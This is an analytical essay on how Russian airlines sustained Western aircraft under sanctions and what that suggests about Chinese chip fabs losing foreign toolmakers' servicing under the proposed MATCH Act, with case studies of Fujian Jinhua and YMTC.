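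Forecasts of passenger numbers were more accurate. For 2025, the Russian research centre Aeroprogress predicted 104.7 million passengers and Rosaviatsia predicted 109.7 million. These totals are the sums of the domestic and international figures in Artemchuk's *Russian airlines reduce number of flights over aircraft shortage* (2025). The airlines carried 108.9 million passengers, according to Interfax's *Russian airlines see overall passenger traffic fall 2.5%, domestic down 3.8%* (2026).

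Predictions for the rest of the decade differ widely. In Yadrov's worst case, 339 aircraft will retire by 2030: 109 foreign aircraft and 230 Russian or Soviet models, some of them 40 to 60 years old. That is about 3% of the foreign aircraft and 19% of the domestic ones each year for five years. So even in the regulator's pessimistic scenario, the sanctioned aircraft last much better than the old domestic ones.

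Sergei Chemezov, head of the state conglomerate Rostec, said in March 2025 that at least 200 Western aircraft would need replacing by 2030, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Needs to Replace Hundreds of Foreign-Made Planes By 2030* (2025). That would be about 6% a year. Chemezov has a reason to choose a high number because Rostec would build the replacements. Alexander Lanetsky, head of an aviation services company, said in January 2026 that the number of aircraft flying could fall by about 10% by the end of the year, according to Mail.ru's *РБК*. That would be more than twice the average rate since 2022.

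Ukraine's intelligence services also publish assessments, but Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in showing that sanctions work. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *russia's Aviation Industry Has No Replacement for Western Aircraft* (February 2026) repeated Yadrov's 339 retirements, correctly labelling them the most pessimistic scenario. Its prediction that the industry's constraints would significantly affect safety and traffic in the coming years is too vague to test. The service has also reported that Russian air freight fell from 9.2 billion tonne-kilometres in 2021 to 1.9 billion in 2024. A drop that large is probably due more to the closing of foreign markets than to worn-out aircraft.

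### How the airlines kept flying

#### Flying less, then flying harder

Russian airlines had spare capacity at first. Stewart and colleagues found that the fleet was flying almost 28% fewer hours than in 2019, and an aircraft that flies less needs less maintenance. They thought reduced flying was a more likely explanation than smuggled parts for the fleet's survival until then.

By 2024 airlines had used up most of that spare capacity. They carried 111.7 million passengers that year, the most since 2019, and according to Odessa Journal the growth came from flying existing aircraft more intensively. More than 96% of seats were full at the summer peak, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russians bring back 30-year-old planes due to aircraft shortage* (2026). Dagaeva's and Yadrov's fleet figures imply that each aircraft in use carried about 86,000 passengers in 2021 and 100,000 in 2025.

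| Year | Passengers on Russian airlines |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 128 million |
| 2021 | 110 million |
| 2022 | 95 million |
| 2023 | 105 million |
| 2024 | 111.7 million |
| 2025 | 108.9 million |

The airlines carried 79.6 million passengers in the first nine months of 2026, according to AEX.RU's *Дмитрий Ядров* (2026). To match 2025 they would need 29.3 million in the last quarter, more than the average for the previous three quarters, which included the summer peak, so traffic will probably fall again. The shortage of aircraft is one reason. Another is that at least 26 airports have limited refuelling, partly because Ukrainian drones have hit Russian refineries, according to Glavcom's *Російський авіапарк розвалюється*.

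#### Stripped aircraft

Russian airlines reportedly began taking parts from stored aircraft as early as July 2022, and Rosaviatsia formally allowed the practice at the end of that year. Nobody has published reliable figures on its extent. *A plane that can no longer fly, but it is flying*, from the Ukrainian outlet razomua.media, states that up to a third of the foreign-made fleet has been used for parts. It cites the broadcaster UATV, which cited Russia's transport ministry.

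A third of the foreign fleet would be about 275 aircraft, twice the roughly 137 that have left the airlines or stand idle beyond the normal level. The claim could still be true if it includes aircraft that were stripped of a few parts and later returned to service, as often happened in the US military. It doesn't fit the other evidence if it counts only aircraft lost for good.

#### Parts and repairs from abroad

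Imports through third countries seem to have partly replaced stripping planes for parts. An aviation analyst told Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) that the practice slowed in 2023 as these imports grew, and said, "As long as there's money, there's supply." An expert quoted by razomua.media described one way this works: an airline in another country buys new parts, supposedly writes off old ones and resells them to Russia. The same article cites a Radio Free Europe finding that American parts reach Russia through intermediaries, none of which had been punished.

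Money for aircraft maintenance is becoming harder to find. Operating profit at 29 Russian airlines almost halved in 2025, to 31 billion roubles, according to Lenta.ru's *Российские авиакомпании растеряли прибыль от продаж* (2026). An Alfa-Bank analyst quoted there expects the cost of keeping aircraft airworthy to keep rising, because components are getting harder to supply and some repairs will need specialist skills. The government plans to cut aircraft maintenance support from 6.1 to 3.6 billion roubles, according to Kyiv Post.

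Some foreign workshops have also kept working on Russian aircraft. In early 2023 Turkish companies were still servicing Aeroflot's jets, although the United States had threatened fines and prison sentences. Rossiya may send two stored Boeing 747s to a friendly country such as Iran for refurbishment, according to Ukrainska Pravda.

#### Looser rules

Russia's aviation regulator, Rosaviatsia, has repeatedly lowered its safety standards, and in late 2022 the government allowed repairs with off-brand parts. The regulator also issues its own certificates, which EU and American authorities do not recognise, for parts taken from aircraft outside the Western servicing system. These changes can make an aircraft legal to fly without improving its condition. They also make fleet counts from before and after 2022 less comparable, because some jets now in use would have been grounded under the old rules.

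#### Old aircraft and other countries' airlines

Russia has hardly built any new airliners. A June 2022 plan called for 108 by the end of 2024, but manufacturers delivered seven, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe. Rostec has instead been restoring 12 stored aircraft, some of them up to 30 years old, and had returned ten to service by January 2026. Those ten equal about two months of write-offs at the 2024 rate.

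Foreign airlines, which can still maintain their aircraft normally, have taken over part of Russia's international traffic. They carried 24.3 million passengers to and from Russia in 2025, up 21% from 2024, according to www1.ru (2026). Russian airlines carried 27.4 million on international routes.

In October 2026 Russia was asking Vietnam for wet leases, in which the lessor supplies aircraft with crews, maintenance and insurance. Vietnam's main carrier flies only Airbus and Boeing jets and would risk American sanctions if it agreed. Ethiopia had already refused a similar request because of that risk, according to Glavcom.

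### Has flying become more dangerous?

An airline can also hide attrition by flying aircraft it would once have grounded, which should show up in the safety record. The evidence is mixed. 112.ua's *The number of incidents involving Russian aircraft reached a record in 2024* reports that Novaya Gazeta Europe counted 208 incidents on Russian passenger aircraft by the end of November 2024, compared with 161 the year before. Incidents therefore rose by 29%, while passenger numbers grew by only 6%. In at least 90 cases the aircraft turned back or made an emergency landing because of a technical fault.

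Officials give a more favourable account. A meeting at Rosaviatsia heard that 2025 had one of the lowest numbers of air accidents in ten years, with fewer only in 2019, according to the Interstate Aviation Committee's *The IAC Chairman took part in the meeting of the Public Council*. This and the newspaper's count of incidents can both be true, because accidents are rarer than incidents, less sensitive to maintenance and often have causes other than worn equipment. But the newspaper's count also depends on how many incidents become public, and officials have an interest in reassuring passengers.

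Failure counts over short periods are especially unreliable. razomua.media reports 11 engine failures in December 2024 and January 2025, against five in the same months a year earlier. If the underlying rate had not changed, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a fifth of the time.

### The Iranian precedent

Iran has kept Western aircraft flying for decades under sanctions, although its fleet is old and unreliable. Iran Air flew Boeing 747s from the 1970s until 2016. Iranian airlines also found ways round the restrictions. In 2015, for example, Mahan Air obtained nine used Airbus jets through an Iraqi airline. Because used aircraft were arriving while old ones were being lost, Iran's attrition rate cannot be calculated from the size of its fleet alone.

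Russia's problem is harder than Iran's in some respects. Russia had to find support for more than 800 foreign aircraft at once, including modern types with engines that few workshops anywhere can overhaul. Iran's airlines had fewer, older and simpler aircraft, and decades to build up their own repair industry. Russia may now send its 747s to Iran, which suggests that Iran's experience is useful.

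### Imports or stripped aircraft?

No published data show how many of the parts in Russian aircraft came from abroad and how many were stripped from other aircraft. But the fleet figures limit how much stripping could have achieved. By June 2026 about 137 foreign-made aircraft were missing from normal service. Of these, 66 had left the airlines' books and 71 were idle beyond the usual number. The upper limit assumes that mechanics stripped all of these aircraft and that every part they took was as good as new.

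Between February 2022 and June 2026, the foreign-made aircraft that remained in service accumulated about 3,300 aircraft-years. Each donor can supply one full set of parts, so for any given part the donors could cover one replacement per

3,300 / 137 = 24 aircraft-years

If a part fails at a rate above about 4% a year, donor aircraft alone could not have met the demand for it. Brakes, tyres and filters need replacing far more often than that, so airlines must have obtained nearly all of them from existing stocks, Russian manufacturers or abroad.

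The D-check schedule leads to a similar conclusion. If the checks are due every 6 to 12 years and the ages of the aircraft were evenly spread, between 36% and 72% of the foreign-made fleet needed one by June 2026. Only about 17% of the fleet was missing, so airlines must have completed or postponed at least half of the checks, and perhaps three-quarters. These shares may be lower for airlines with young fleets, because more of their aircraft had not yet reached their first D check.

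The fleet has therefore probably shrunk slowly mainly because of imported parts, foreign and domestic repairs, and postponed maintenance, with stripping mainly supplying expensive parts that rarely fail. This fits the analyst's remark that stripping slowed as imports grew. If no parts or outside help had reached Russia and airlines had grounded every aircraft that came due for a D check, they would have lost between 8% and 17% of the original fleet each year, two to four times the observed 4%. That assumption is pessimistic, because Russian mechanics could have done some of the checks with parts from stripped aircraft. Even so, the 4% rate should not be used as an estimate for an embargo that actually stopped the parts.

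## How much do China's chip factories depend on foreign toolmakers' engineers and parts?

Russian airlines kept flying largely because parts kept reaching them. China's chip factories also still get most of the foreign parts and servicing they need, but they need them more often than airlines do. An airliner flies for many months between major checks, whereas some parts of a chip-making tool wear with every wafer. American toolmakers are no longer allowed to service China's advanced chip factories. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers still do, but in December 2026 Congress was close to passing a law that could stop them.

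### Keeping a lithography scanner accurate

A lithography scanner prints the pattern of one layer of a chip. It shines laser light through a mask that carries the pattern, then through a large lens and a thin film of water, onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other tools carve the pattern into the material underneath, and the fab repeats the cycle dozens of times.

Each layer of a chip has to land almost exactly on the one below, and engineers call the accuracy of this placement overlay. The most common immersion scanner in China, ASML's NXT:1980i, has a resolution of 38 nanometres and an overlay of 2.5 nanometres between layers printed on different machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. China's most advanced chips have features too fine for one exposure, so fabs print them in several exposures that must all line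 up.

Fabs calibrate their scanners constantly. The scanner measures each wafer's position before exposing it, other instruments measure how far the new layer missed its target, and the fab uses that error to correct later exposures, as Hardwareluxx's *Lithografie im Chipkrieg* explains. This works while the errors are steady, but not when a worn part makes them vary from one wafer to the next.

Technicians also stop the scanner for scheduled maintenance. They clean the table that holds the wafer, change filters and seals in the water system, and inspect the nozzle that keeps the water under the lens. A single particle on the table can bend a wafer enough to blur the pattern, and a bubble in the water can leave a defect.

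The light source, an excimer laser, wears out with use. It makes ultraviolet light by firing electrical discharges through a gas mixture containing fluorine. The discharges erode the electrodes and use up the gas, so engineers refill the gas regularly and replace whole modules when their output weakens. These lasers fire about 6,000 times a second. At that rate, a module good for 30 billion pulses, for example, would last 58 days of continuous running, and longer in practice because the laser pauses between exposures.

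Lenses last much longer, but ultraviolet light and heat slowly change them. The scanner compensates by adjusting movable elements until they reach the end of their range. Engineers then have to replace part of the optics, realign the machine and match it to the fab's other scanners. Software controls all of this and helps engineers trace faults, and a redesigned spare part may need a newer version of the software.

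### Keeping an etching tool consistent

An etching tool, or etcher, removes material from the wafer with plasma, an electrically charged gas. The plasma also wears down parts inside the chamber. As the ring around the wafer wears, the rate at which material comes off near the wafer's edge changes. Residue also builds up on the chamber walls and eventually flakes onto the wafers.

After a set number of hours of running plasma, technicians open the chamber, replace the worn parts and clean the rest. They then pump out the air, check for leaks and run dummy wafers until the walls have a stable coating. Before production resumes, they test the etching rate, its evenness across the wafer and the number of stray particles, and compare the results with those from the fab's other chambers.

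Two other components fail less often but are harder to replace. The electrostatic chuck holds the wafer in place with electric charge and controls its temperature. The radio-frequency generator and its matching network deliver the power that sustains the plasma, so a drift in their output changes the etching rate.

### Who could do this work without the maker?

ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, station full-time staff at Chinese fabs to do preventive maintenance, calibration and part swaps, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Most of these engineers are Chinese and live in China, and some work for subcontractors. If the toolmakers withdrew, fabs could hire these engineers, probably at higher salaries. The specialists ASML sends from the Netherlands for difficult jobs would be harder to replace.

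ChinaTalk therefore expects parts to be a bigger problem than labour. The supply of parts depends heavily on companies other than the toolmaker. ASML's scanners use lasers from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Japan's Gigaphoton, which might be able to keep delivering after ASML left. Beijing RSLaser could try to replace both suppliers. Unauthorised copies of tool parts are also common in the industry.

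The table gives a rough division of the work, judged from the evidence above because no toolmaker or Chinese fab publishes such a list.

| Work | Who could do it without the maker | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and routine part swaps | The fab's technicians and the maker's former local engineers | Slower work at first |
| Worn etching-chamber parts | Chinese and other third-party suppliers | Copies may wear faster or shed particles |
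| Chucks and power supplies for etchers | Some Chinese suppliers | Matching the original closely enough |
| Laser gas and modules for scanners | Gigaphoton if the law allows it, perhaps RSLaser | Reliability in constant use |
| Scanner calibration after a major repair | ASML's former local engineers | Access to ASML's software and specialists |
| Projection lenses | Probably nobody in China | Precision of manufacture |
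| Software updates | The maker | Usually not urgent |

American lawmakers have also listed components that China may be unable to replace. The U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a revision of the bill discussed below, would direct officials to consider controls on electrostatic chucks, ultraviolet light sources, optics, lasers, and certain radio-frequency generators and matching networks.

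Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs have also begun to upgrade their ASML scanners, apparently with help from companies other than ASML. That suggests local skill with these machines, although the fabs could still call ASML if an upgrade went wrong.

Etchers that can't be repaired are also easier for China to replace than scanners. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese etching tools and deposition tools, which add thin layers of material to the wafer, are at or near the level that advanced chips require, though they may be slower and too few to replace whole fleets quickly. China has no comparable substitute for ASML's scanners yet.

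### How large is the servicing business?

ASML earned 2.762 billion euros from maintaining and upgrading machines it had already sold in the second quarter of 2026, a pace of about 11 billion a year. Its service revenue from China is usually put at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), or roughly a tenth of the total. ASML has much more to lose from a ban on selling new machines. IO+ puts the total Chinese sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

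The money is spent on a large and young fleet of machines. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington research group, estimates that Chinese chipmakers imported 343 immersion scanners from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, not counting those in foreign-owned fabs. Of these, 270 are NXT:1980i models. Tom's Hardware considers the total plausible but notes that the yearly figures cannot be confirmed from ASML's accounts, and that nobody knows how many of the scanners are running.

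About 179 of the 343 scanners arrived in 2024 and 2025 and cost more than $13 billion, or about $73 million each. Even if all of ASML's service revenue in China came from these 343 scanners, upkeep would cost only $3 million to $4.4 million per machine a year, or 4–6% of the price of a new one. Chinese fabs could therefore afford several times the normal price for parts. If a cut-off came soon, more than half the scanners would be past the early period when new machines tend to fail, but still well short of old age.

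New purchases have slowed. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 14% in the second quarter of 2026.

### The rules in force

#### American companies and American staff

Since October 2022, "US persons" have needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China, and servicing a tool counts as support. The term covers US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, anyone in the United States, and American companies. ChinaTalk reports that the three large American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, therefore cannot service advanced Chinese fabs.

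Restrictions on US persons leave a gap when a toolmaker has factories and staff outside the United States. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, described a type of etching chamber that Lam could not export to China from its American factories. Lam's Malaysian factory could legally sell the same chamber to an advanced Chinese fab as long as no US person helped make, sell, install or service it. The United States tightened its rules on foreign-made tools in December 2024, after that account, so the gap may be smaller now.

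The rule affects ASML less. Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, said in 2024 that ASML could service restricted Chinese fabs as long as it used no American content. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*, he expected even a tighter American ban to have little effect on the company's finances because it would cover only a few fabs. He said this before Chinese fabs bought most of their current scanners.

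#### Dutch and Japanese companies

The Netherlands has required export licences for ASML's more advanced immersion scanners since September 2023 and for the NXT:1980i since September 2024. Tom's Hardware's *ASML Faces Even Stricter Dutch and U.S. Controls* cites a Bloomberg report that new Dutch rules would also require ASML to get government permission before repairing, servicing or supplying parts for its scanners in China, including older non-immersion models.

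The Dutch licence requirement restricts servicing only if the government refuses licences, and it evidently has not refused them all. ChinaTalk wrote in 2026 that the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service equipment in Chinese fabs, including types the companies could no longer sell there.

#### Foreign-owned fabs in China

South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix and Taiwan's TSMC also run fabs in China. For several years they had standing American permission to bring in tools and parts. At the end of 2025 the United States replaced it with one-year licences, so these fabs can still get supplies, but their access is less certain.

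### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, intended to bring allied countries' export controls into line with American ones. One aim was to close loopholes in the rules on servicing, according to *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026).

The bill gives allied governments a deadline to adopt matching controls. If they miss it, the United States would impose the controls itself on foreign companies whose products depend on American technology. It could do this because almost every advanced tool contains some American technology. The bill covers any foreign item with more than zero American content, and also items containing chips that were presumably designed or made with American technology.

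The bill's definition of servicing covers nearly everything a maker does after a sale, in person or remotely, including calibration, repairs, software updates, training and maintenance advice.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). By then the bill's sponsor had offered a softer version, which the table compares with the original, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026).

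| | First House text, 2 April | Revised House text, April |
|---|---|---|
| Servicing at listed fabs | Needs a licence, which officials must refuse | Needs a licence, with no explicit policy of refusal |
| Tools and parts for listed fabs | Banned | Banned |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Listed fabs | Any that make advanced chips, and all sites ever tied to five named chipmakers or to Chinese toolmakers | Any that make advanced chips, and sites of three named chipmakers or of Chinese toolmakers |

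The five chipmakers are SMIC, which makes most of China's advanced processors; the memory makers CXMT and YMTC; Huawei; and Hua Hong. The revision no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong, although any fab of theirs that makes advanced chips would still count. Both texts exempt existing foreign-owned fabs as long as they stay foreign-owned.

The softening may matter less than it seems. The revision lets an ASML engineer apply for a licence to repair a scanner at SMIC, but still bans the export of parts there. If ChinaTalk is right that parts are the main difficulty, an engineer would be of limited use without them. The licence wording is also unclear. Under the revision, officials must certify each year that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", a requirement that comes immediately after a clause about refusing export applications by default. A strict administration could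 take that to mean that servicing applications should be refused by default too.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) kept the 150 days and the policy of refusing servicing licences. In early December 2026, leaders of both chambers agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Eastland reports that this version, which was not yet law, would let companies service restricted tools with American permission.

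If the president signs the defence bill at the end of December, a 240-day deadline would fall in late August 2027, or late October with the extension. That would give Chinese fabs eight to ten months to stock up on parts. Officials who want the extension would have to explain how they have tried to prevent stockpiling.

Allied governments may resist. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, objects mainly to Washington imposing rules on companies outside the United States, according to *ASML chief warns tighter China restrictions would speed rival tools*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that relays Reuters reporting. IO+ reports that under decrees China issued in 2026, foreign companies risk severe punishment if they drop contracts because of another country's sanctions. ASML could therefore be penalised in one country for obeying the other's rules. ChinaTalk expects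 the American administration to enforce the act only as far as it must.

### How fast would the fabs decline?

Published forecasts predict that chipmaking tools would fail soon after a full servicing ban, but they give little explanation. ChinaTalk reports that "some experts" think all the affected tools would stop working within a year, but it doesn't name the experts or give a calculation. An earlier summary on the Tom's Hardware forum, *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China*, said that ASML's advanced scanners "may become inoperable next year" without the company's service. ASML continued to service the machines, so nobody has tested that prediction.

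Other analysts expect a gradual decline. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, expects lost maintenance to reduce efficiency, yield (the share of usable chips) and the time tools spend running. It gives no figures, and notes that fabs could stock up on spare parts or hire independent repairers. ChinaTalk itself doubts that the fabs would suddenly stop, but thinks that if ASML's machines did stop working, China could be unable to make advanced chips for some years.

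#### What a one-year collapse would require

Nearly all scanners would stop within a year only if each used up some part that nobody else can supply and the fabs have not stocked. If the part failed at random and mechanics could move working copies freely between machines, it would have to fail 2.3 times per scanner per year to stop 90% of them, by the formula for perfect swapping. Few parts of a working scanner can fail that often. Laser modules are the most likely to, because they wear with use, but other companies might be able to supply them. Upkeep costs so little compared with the machine that a fab could also buy two years' worth of laser modules before the ban began.

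The fabs are therefore unlikely to collapse within a year unless the ban takes them by surprise and also covers Gigaphoton. A long decline is more plausible, with some tools lost early because their faults need a specialist from the Netherlands.

#### Yield would fall before the machines stopped

SMIC's advanced chip production is especially vulnerable to worn tools because its yield is already low. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that industry insiders estimate a yield of about 40% for advanced chips made on older scanners, compared with the usual 80%.

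In a standard simple model, defects fall at random and one defect ruins a chip. The yield is then

Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Doubling the defect rate squares the yield. A fab at 80% would drop to 64%, losing a fifth of its good chips, while one at 40% would drop to 16%, losing three-fifths. Poor maintenance would thus reduce the output of advanced chips long before the number of working scanners fell much. The model is crude, because misaligned layers tend to ruin many neighbouring chips at once, but the greater vulnerability of low-yield production probably holds in general.

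#### AI chips need few scanners

AI chips use a tiny part of China's lithography capacity. In *The Lithography Loophole*, an American Enterprise Institute report that calls for limits on servicing, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) expect China's lithography fleet to be able to print millions of high-end processor dies in 2026. Suppose the number is three million. About 80 large dies fit on a wafer, and at a 40% yield 32 of them work, so three million working dies need about 94,000 wafers. If each wafer passes through an immersion scanner 40 times and a scanner handles 3,000 passes a day, the work occupies three or four scanners for a year.

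The number of exposures and the daily throughput are assumptions, but even if production needed five times as many scanners as estimated, fewer than 20 of the 343 would be enough. Making the memory chips that AI processors need would take more scanners, and every fab needs spare capacity. Still, the comparison suggests that a government willing to give up making other chips could keep AI chip production going with a small part of the fleet and use the rest for spare parts.

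With 270 scanners of one type, of which only 20 have to run, and a part that fails at a rate of 50% a year, perfect swapping would last

ln(270/20) / 0.5 = 5.2 years

It would last longer if the idle scanners did not wear. The estimate is optimistic because several competing companies own the scanners, and because some repairs need skills that may exist only at ASML. It also ignores the damage to the rest of the economy. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. The fabs that make them use the same kinds of scanner.

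### Would a ban speed up Chinese replacements?

Opponents of a servicing ban argue that it would help China's toolmakers more than it would hurt the fabs. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, made this case to Reuters by comparing China to a man left in a desert without food, who would soon plant a garden. ASML would lose sales under the new rules, but some independent analysts agree with him. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in CNA's *China's home-grown DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*, thinks that withdrawing ASML's engineers would greatly help Chinese efforts to build immersion scanners. Chinese fabs now have little reason to risk production on unproven domestic machines. A ban would give them one, and toolmakers improve their machines by learning from customers' problems.

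Lithos Graphein, the pseudonym of a lithography veteran, argues that without ASML, the existing scanners would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company trying to enter the business. It could hire ASML's local staff, dismantle the machines and study their data. A Chinese company could take a scanner apart today, but it would sacrifice a $73 million machine and probably its owner's good relations with ASML. After a ban, there would be no such relations to protect, and as scanners broke down, more could be dismantled without sacrificing a working machine.

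Recent trends only partly support the argument. The broker Bernstein estimates that China's self-sufficiency in chip-making equipment rose from 16% in 2024 to 21% in 2025. The domestic share reached 27% in deposition and 31% in one common type of etching, areas where American companies had faced restrictions. But China was already subsidising its toolmakers before those restrictions, and the figures cover sales of new tools, so they cannot show how much the loss of servicing contributed.

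China is far behind in making scanners. The Information, a technology news site, reported that China would make about five immersion scanners in 2026 and around 20 in 2027. Triolo and an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies urged caution, because earlier claims had proved false and a delivered machine may still be far from running around the clock. The investment bank UBS expects China to produce immersion scanners in high volume within two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*.

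At 20 scanners a year, replacing all 343 imported ones would take 17 years, but replacing the 20 or fewer that AI chips might need would take a year at most. The replacements would have to match the accuracy of ASML's scanners, and their maker would have to provide the lasers, lenses and trained engineers to keep them running.

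## What happened to fabs whose toolmakers withdrew?

Since 2018, American export rules have twice made toolmakers pull their engineers out of a Chinese memory-chip maker within days. Fujian Jinhua's fab was still starting up, and it reportedly stopped production about five months later. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) was already selling chips in volume, and its fabs are still running four years later. These are the best available tests of the forecast that tools would stop working within a year of losing their maker's support. Neither company is known to have published figures on how fast its machines wore out, so most of the evidence comes from what each kept producing.

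### Fujian Jinhua

Jinhua, a state-backed company founded in 2016, built a $6 billion plant in the city of Jinjiang to make DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. It was developing the manufacturing process with UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker. On 29 October 2018 the US Commerce Department restricted American exports to Jinhua, effective the next day, Dai reported in the South China Morning Post.

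The department said Jinhua was "nearing completion of substantial production capacity", according to DatacenterDynamics. But Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018) describes only a pilot line producing 5,000 usable wafers a month, 8% of the 60,000 planned.

Applied Materials' staff left on the day the United States announced the ban. KLA and Lam also recalled their engineers, and ASML's engineers left within days, abandoning their work on a second line. Many Jinhua employees learned of the departures only afterwards, so an orderly handover was unlikely. UMC suspended its research for Jinhua on 31 October. More than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers it had sent eventually returned to Taiwan, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*.

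Jinhua's managers tried to carry on by looking for equipment in Japan and South Korea, and Naura, a Beijing toolmaker, kept delivering. But Silicon UK cites a Financial Times report that production would stop by March 2019 because imported materials were running out, and later media reports suggest it did.

None of these accounts mentions a broken machine. Jinhua ran out of consumables at about the same time it lost the people who knew the process. Its collapse therefore shows how quickly a fab can stop when it loses all its foreign help, but it is weak evidence of how long the tools would have lasted.

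More spare parts would not have saved the project either, because most of the planned capacity depended on tools that were not yet running, and new tools need the most expert attention. Gerald Yin, head of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, says that even new systems from the world's largest toolmakers typically need two to three years of tuning at a leading fab, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs*.

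### YMTC

YMTC, based in Wuhan, makes NAND flash, the memory that stores data in phones and solid-state drives. Its chips stack memory cells in layers, and more layers mean more storage on the same area of silicon. When the United States issued export rules in October 2022, YMTC was producing 128-layer chips and had just unveiled one with 232 layers. The rules restricted both equipment and support by US persons for making NAND chips with 128 layers or more.

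Applied Materials, KLA and Lam began withdrawing staff from YMTC that week, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, mentions dozens of technical support staff and a pause in tool upgrades. The suppliers also stopped supporting tools they had already installed. Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* reports that four toolmakers ended sales and support.

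YMTC also let some core employees with US citizenship resign to avoid breaking the rules, according to TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions* (2022). In December 2022 the United States put YMTC on its Entity List, so American companies need a licence to supply it.

It is unclear how complete the withdrawal was or how long it lasted. Mezha (2022), relaying the same Wall Street Journal report, describes the departure of the suppliers' staff as temporary. The toolmakers could apply for licences to resume support, but no public record shows whether they got any. ASML could keep servicing its scanners.

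#### The first year

YMTC's expansion suffered first. In February 2023 it reportedly laid off a tenth of its workforce, cancelled equipment orders and delayed new plants. It lost 19.2 billion yuan that year, according to *长存控股闯关IPO*, an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing on the stock-market prospectus of YMTC's parent company. But memory prices had slumped, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were also cutting investment in flash memory, so the loss can't be divided between sanctions and the market.

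The chips themselves are better evidence. In October 2023, a year after the American engineers began to leave, the analysis firm TechInsights reported that YMTC was shipping a new 232-layer chip that stored more data per square millimetre than any earlier chip. Chinese replacement tools probably did not make most of it, because, according to Tom's Hardware, an etching or deposition tool usually takes 18 to 24 months to go from installation to qualified production on an advanced line. One installed in October 2022 would have been ready between April and October 2024.

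So unless YMTC rushed its qualifications or began them well before the ban, most of the tools used to make that chip were already in place when the engineers left. At least some American tools evidently ran for a year with little or no support from their makers. That counts against the forecast of a general collapse within a year, though it isn't evidence about ASML's scanners. It also doesn't show how many machines were still running, because a fab can make a record-breaking chip with a fraction of its tools.

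#### Replacing the American tools

Staying in production was expensive. In 2023 YMTC received about $7 billion from state-backed investors, more than Jinhua's entire plant cost. By October it was raising billions more, because replacing American equipment and developing new components had reportedly used up the first sum.

Reuters reported in July 2026 that YMTC had replaced around half of its equipment with Chinese-made machinery since being put on the Entity List. If every machine it replaced had worn out, the loss would be about 18% a year. The true figure is probably lower, because YMTC also had good reason to replace American machines that still worked. And if "replaced" only means Chinese tools now make up half of a larger fleet, the report contains no information about how long the old ones lasted.

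#### What remains unpublished

YMTC's recent results are almost useless for measuring how many tools it has lost. Caijing reports that in the first quarter of 2026 its NAND production lines ran at 98.02% of capacity and its parent company made a profit of 33.4 billion yuan. Average NAND prices were 173% above their 2025 level, so YMTC had a strong incentive to run every working tool. Utilisation also depends on what the company counts as capacity, so it doesn't fall if a fab writes off a dead machine and lowers its stated capacity.

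YMTC's growth could likewise hide losses, because the company is buying equipment fast enough to lose a large share of its old tools and still grow. According to 段's *美國制裁沒擋住！長江存儲啟動IPO拚逆襲*, its two Wuhan fabs can process about 200,000 wafers a month between them, and a third fab is due to start at the end of 2026. Over the period the prospectus covers, YMTC's parent spent 96.4 billion yuan on long-term assets, nearly twice its depreciation and amortisation of 50.9 billion.

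Caijing's account of the prospectus does not include the figures that would settle the question, which are yield, the hours each tool is available, and the number of 2022 machines still in use. The most recent public yield figure seems to be 30–40%, for trial production of the 128-layer chip in 2020 and 2021, before the withdrawal.

### Stockpiles, second-hand tools and local suppliers

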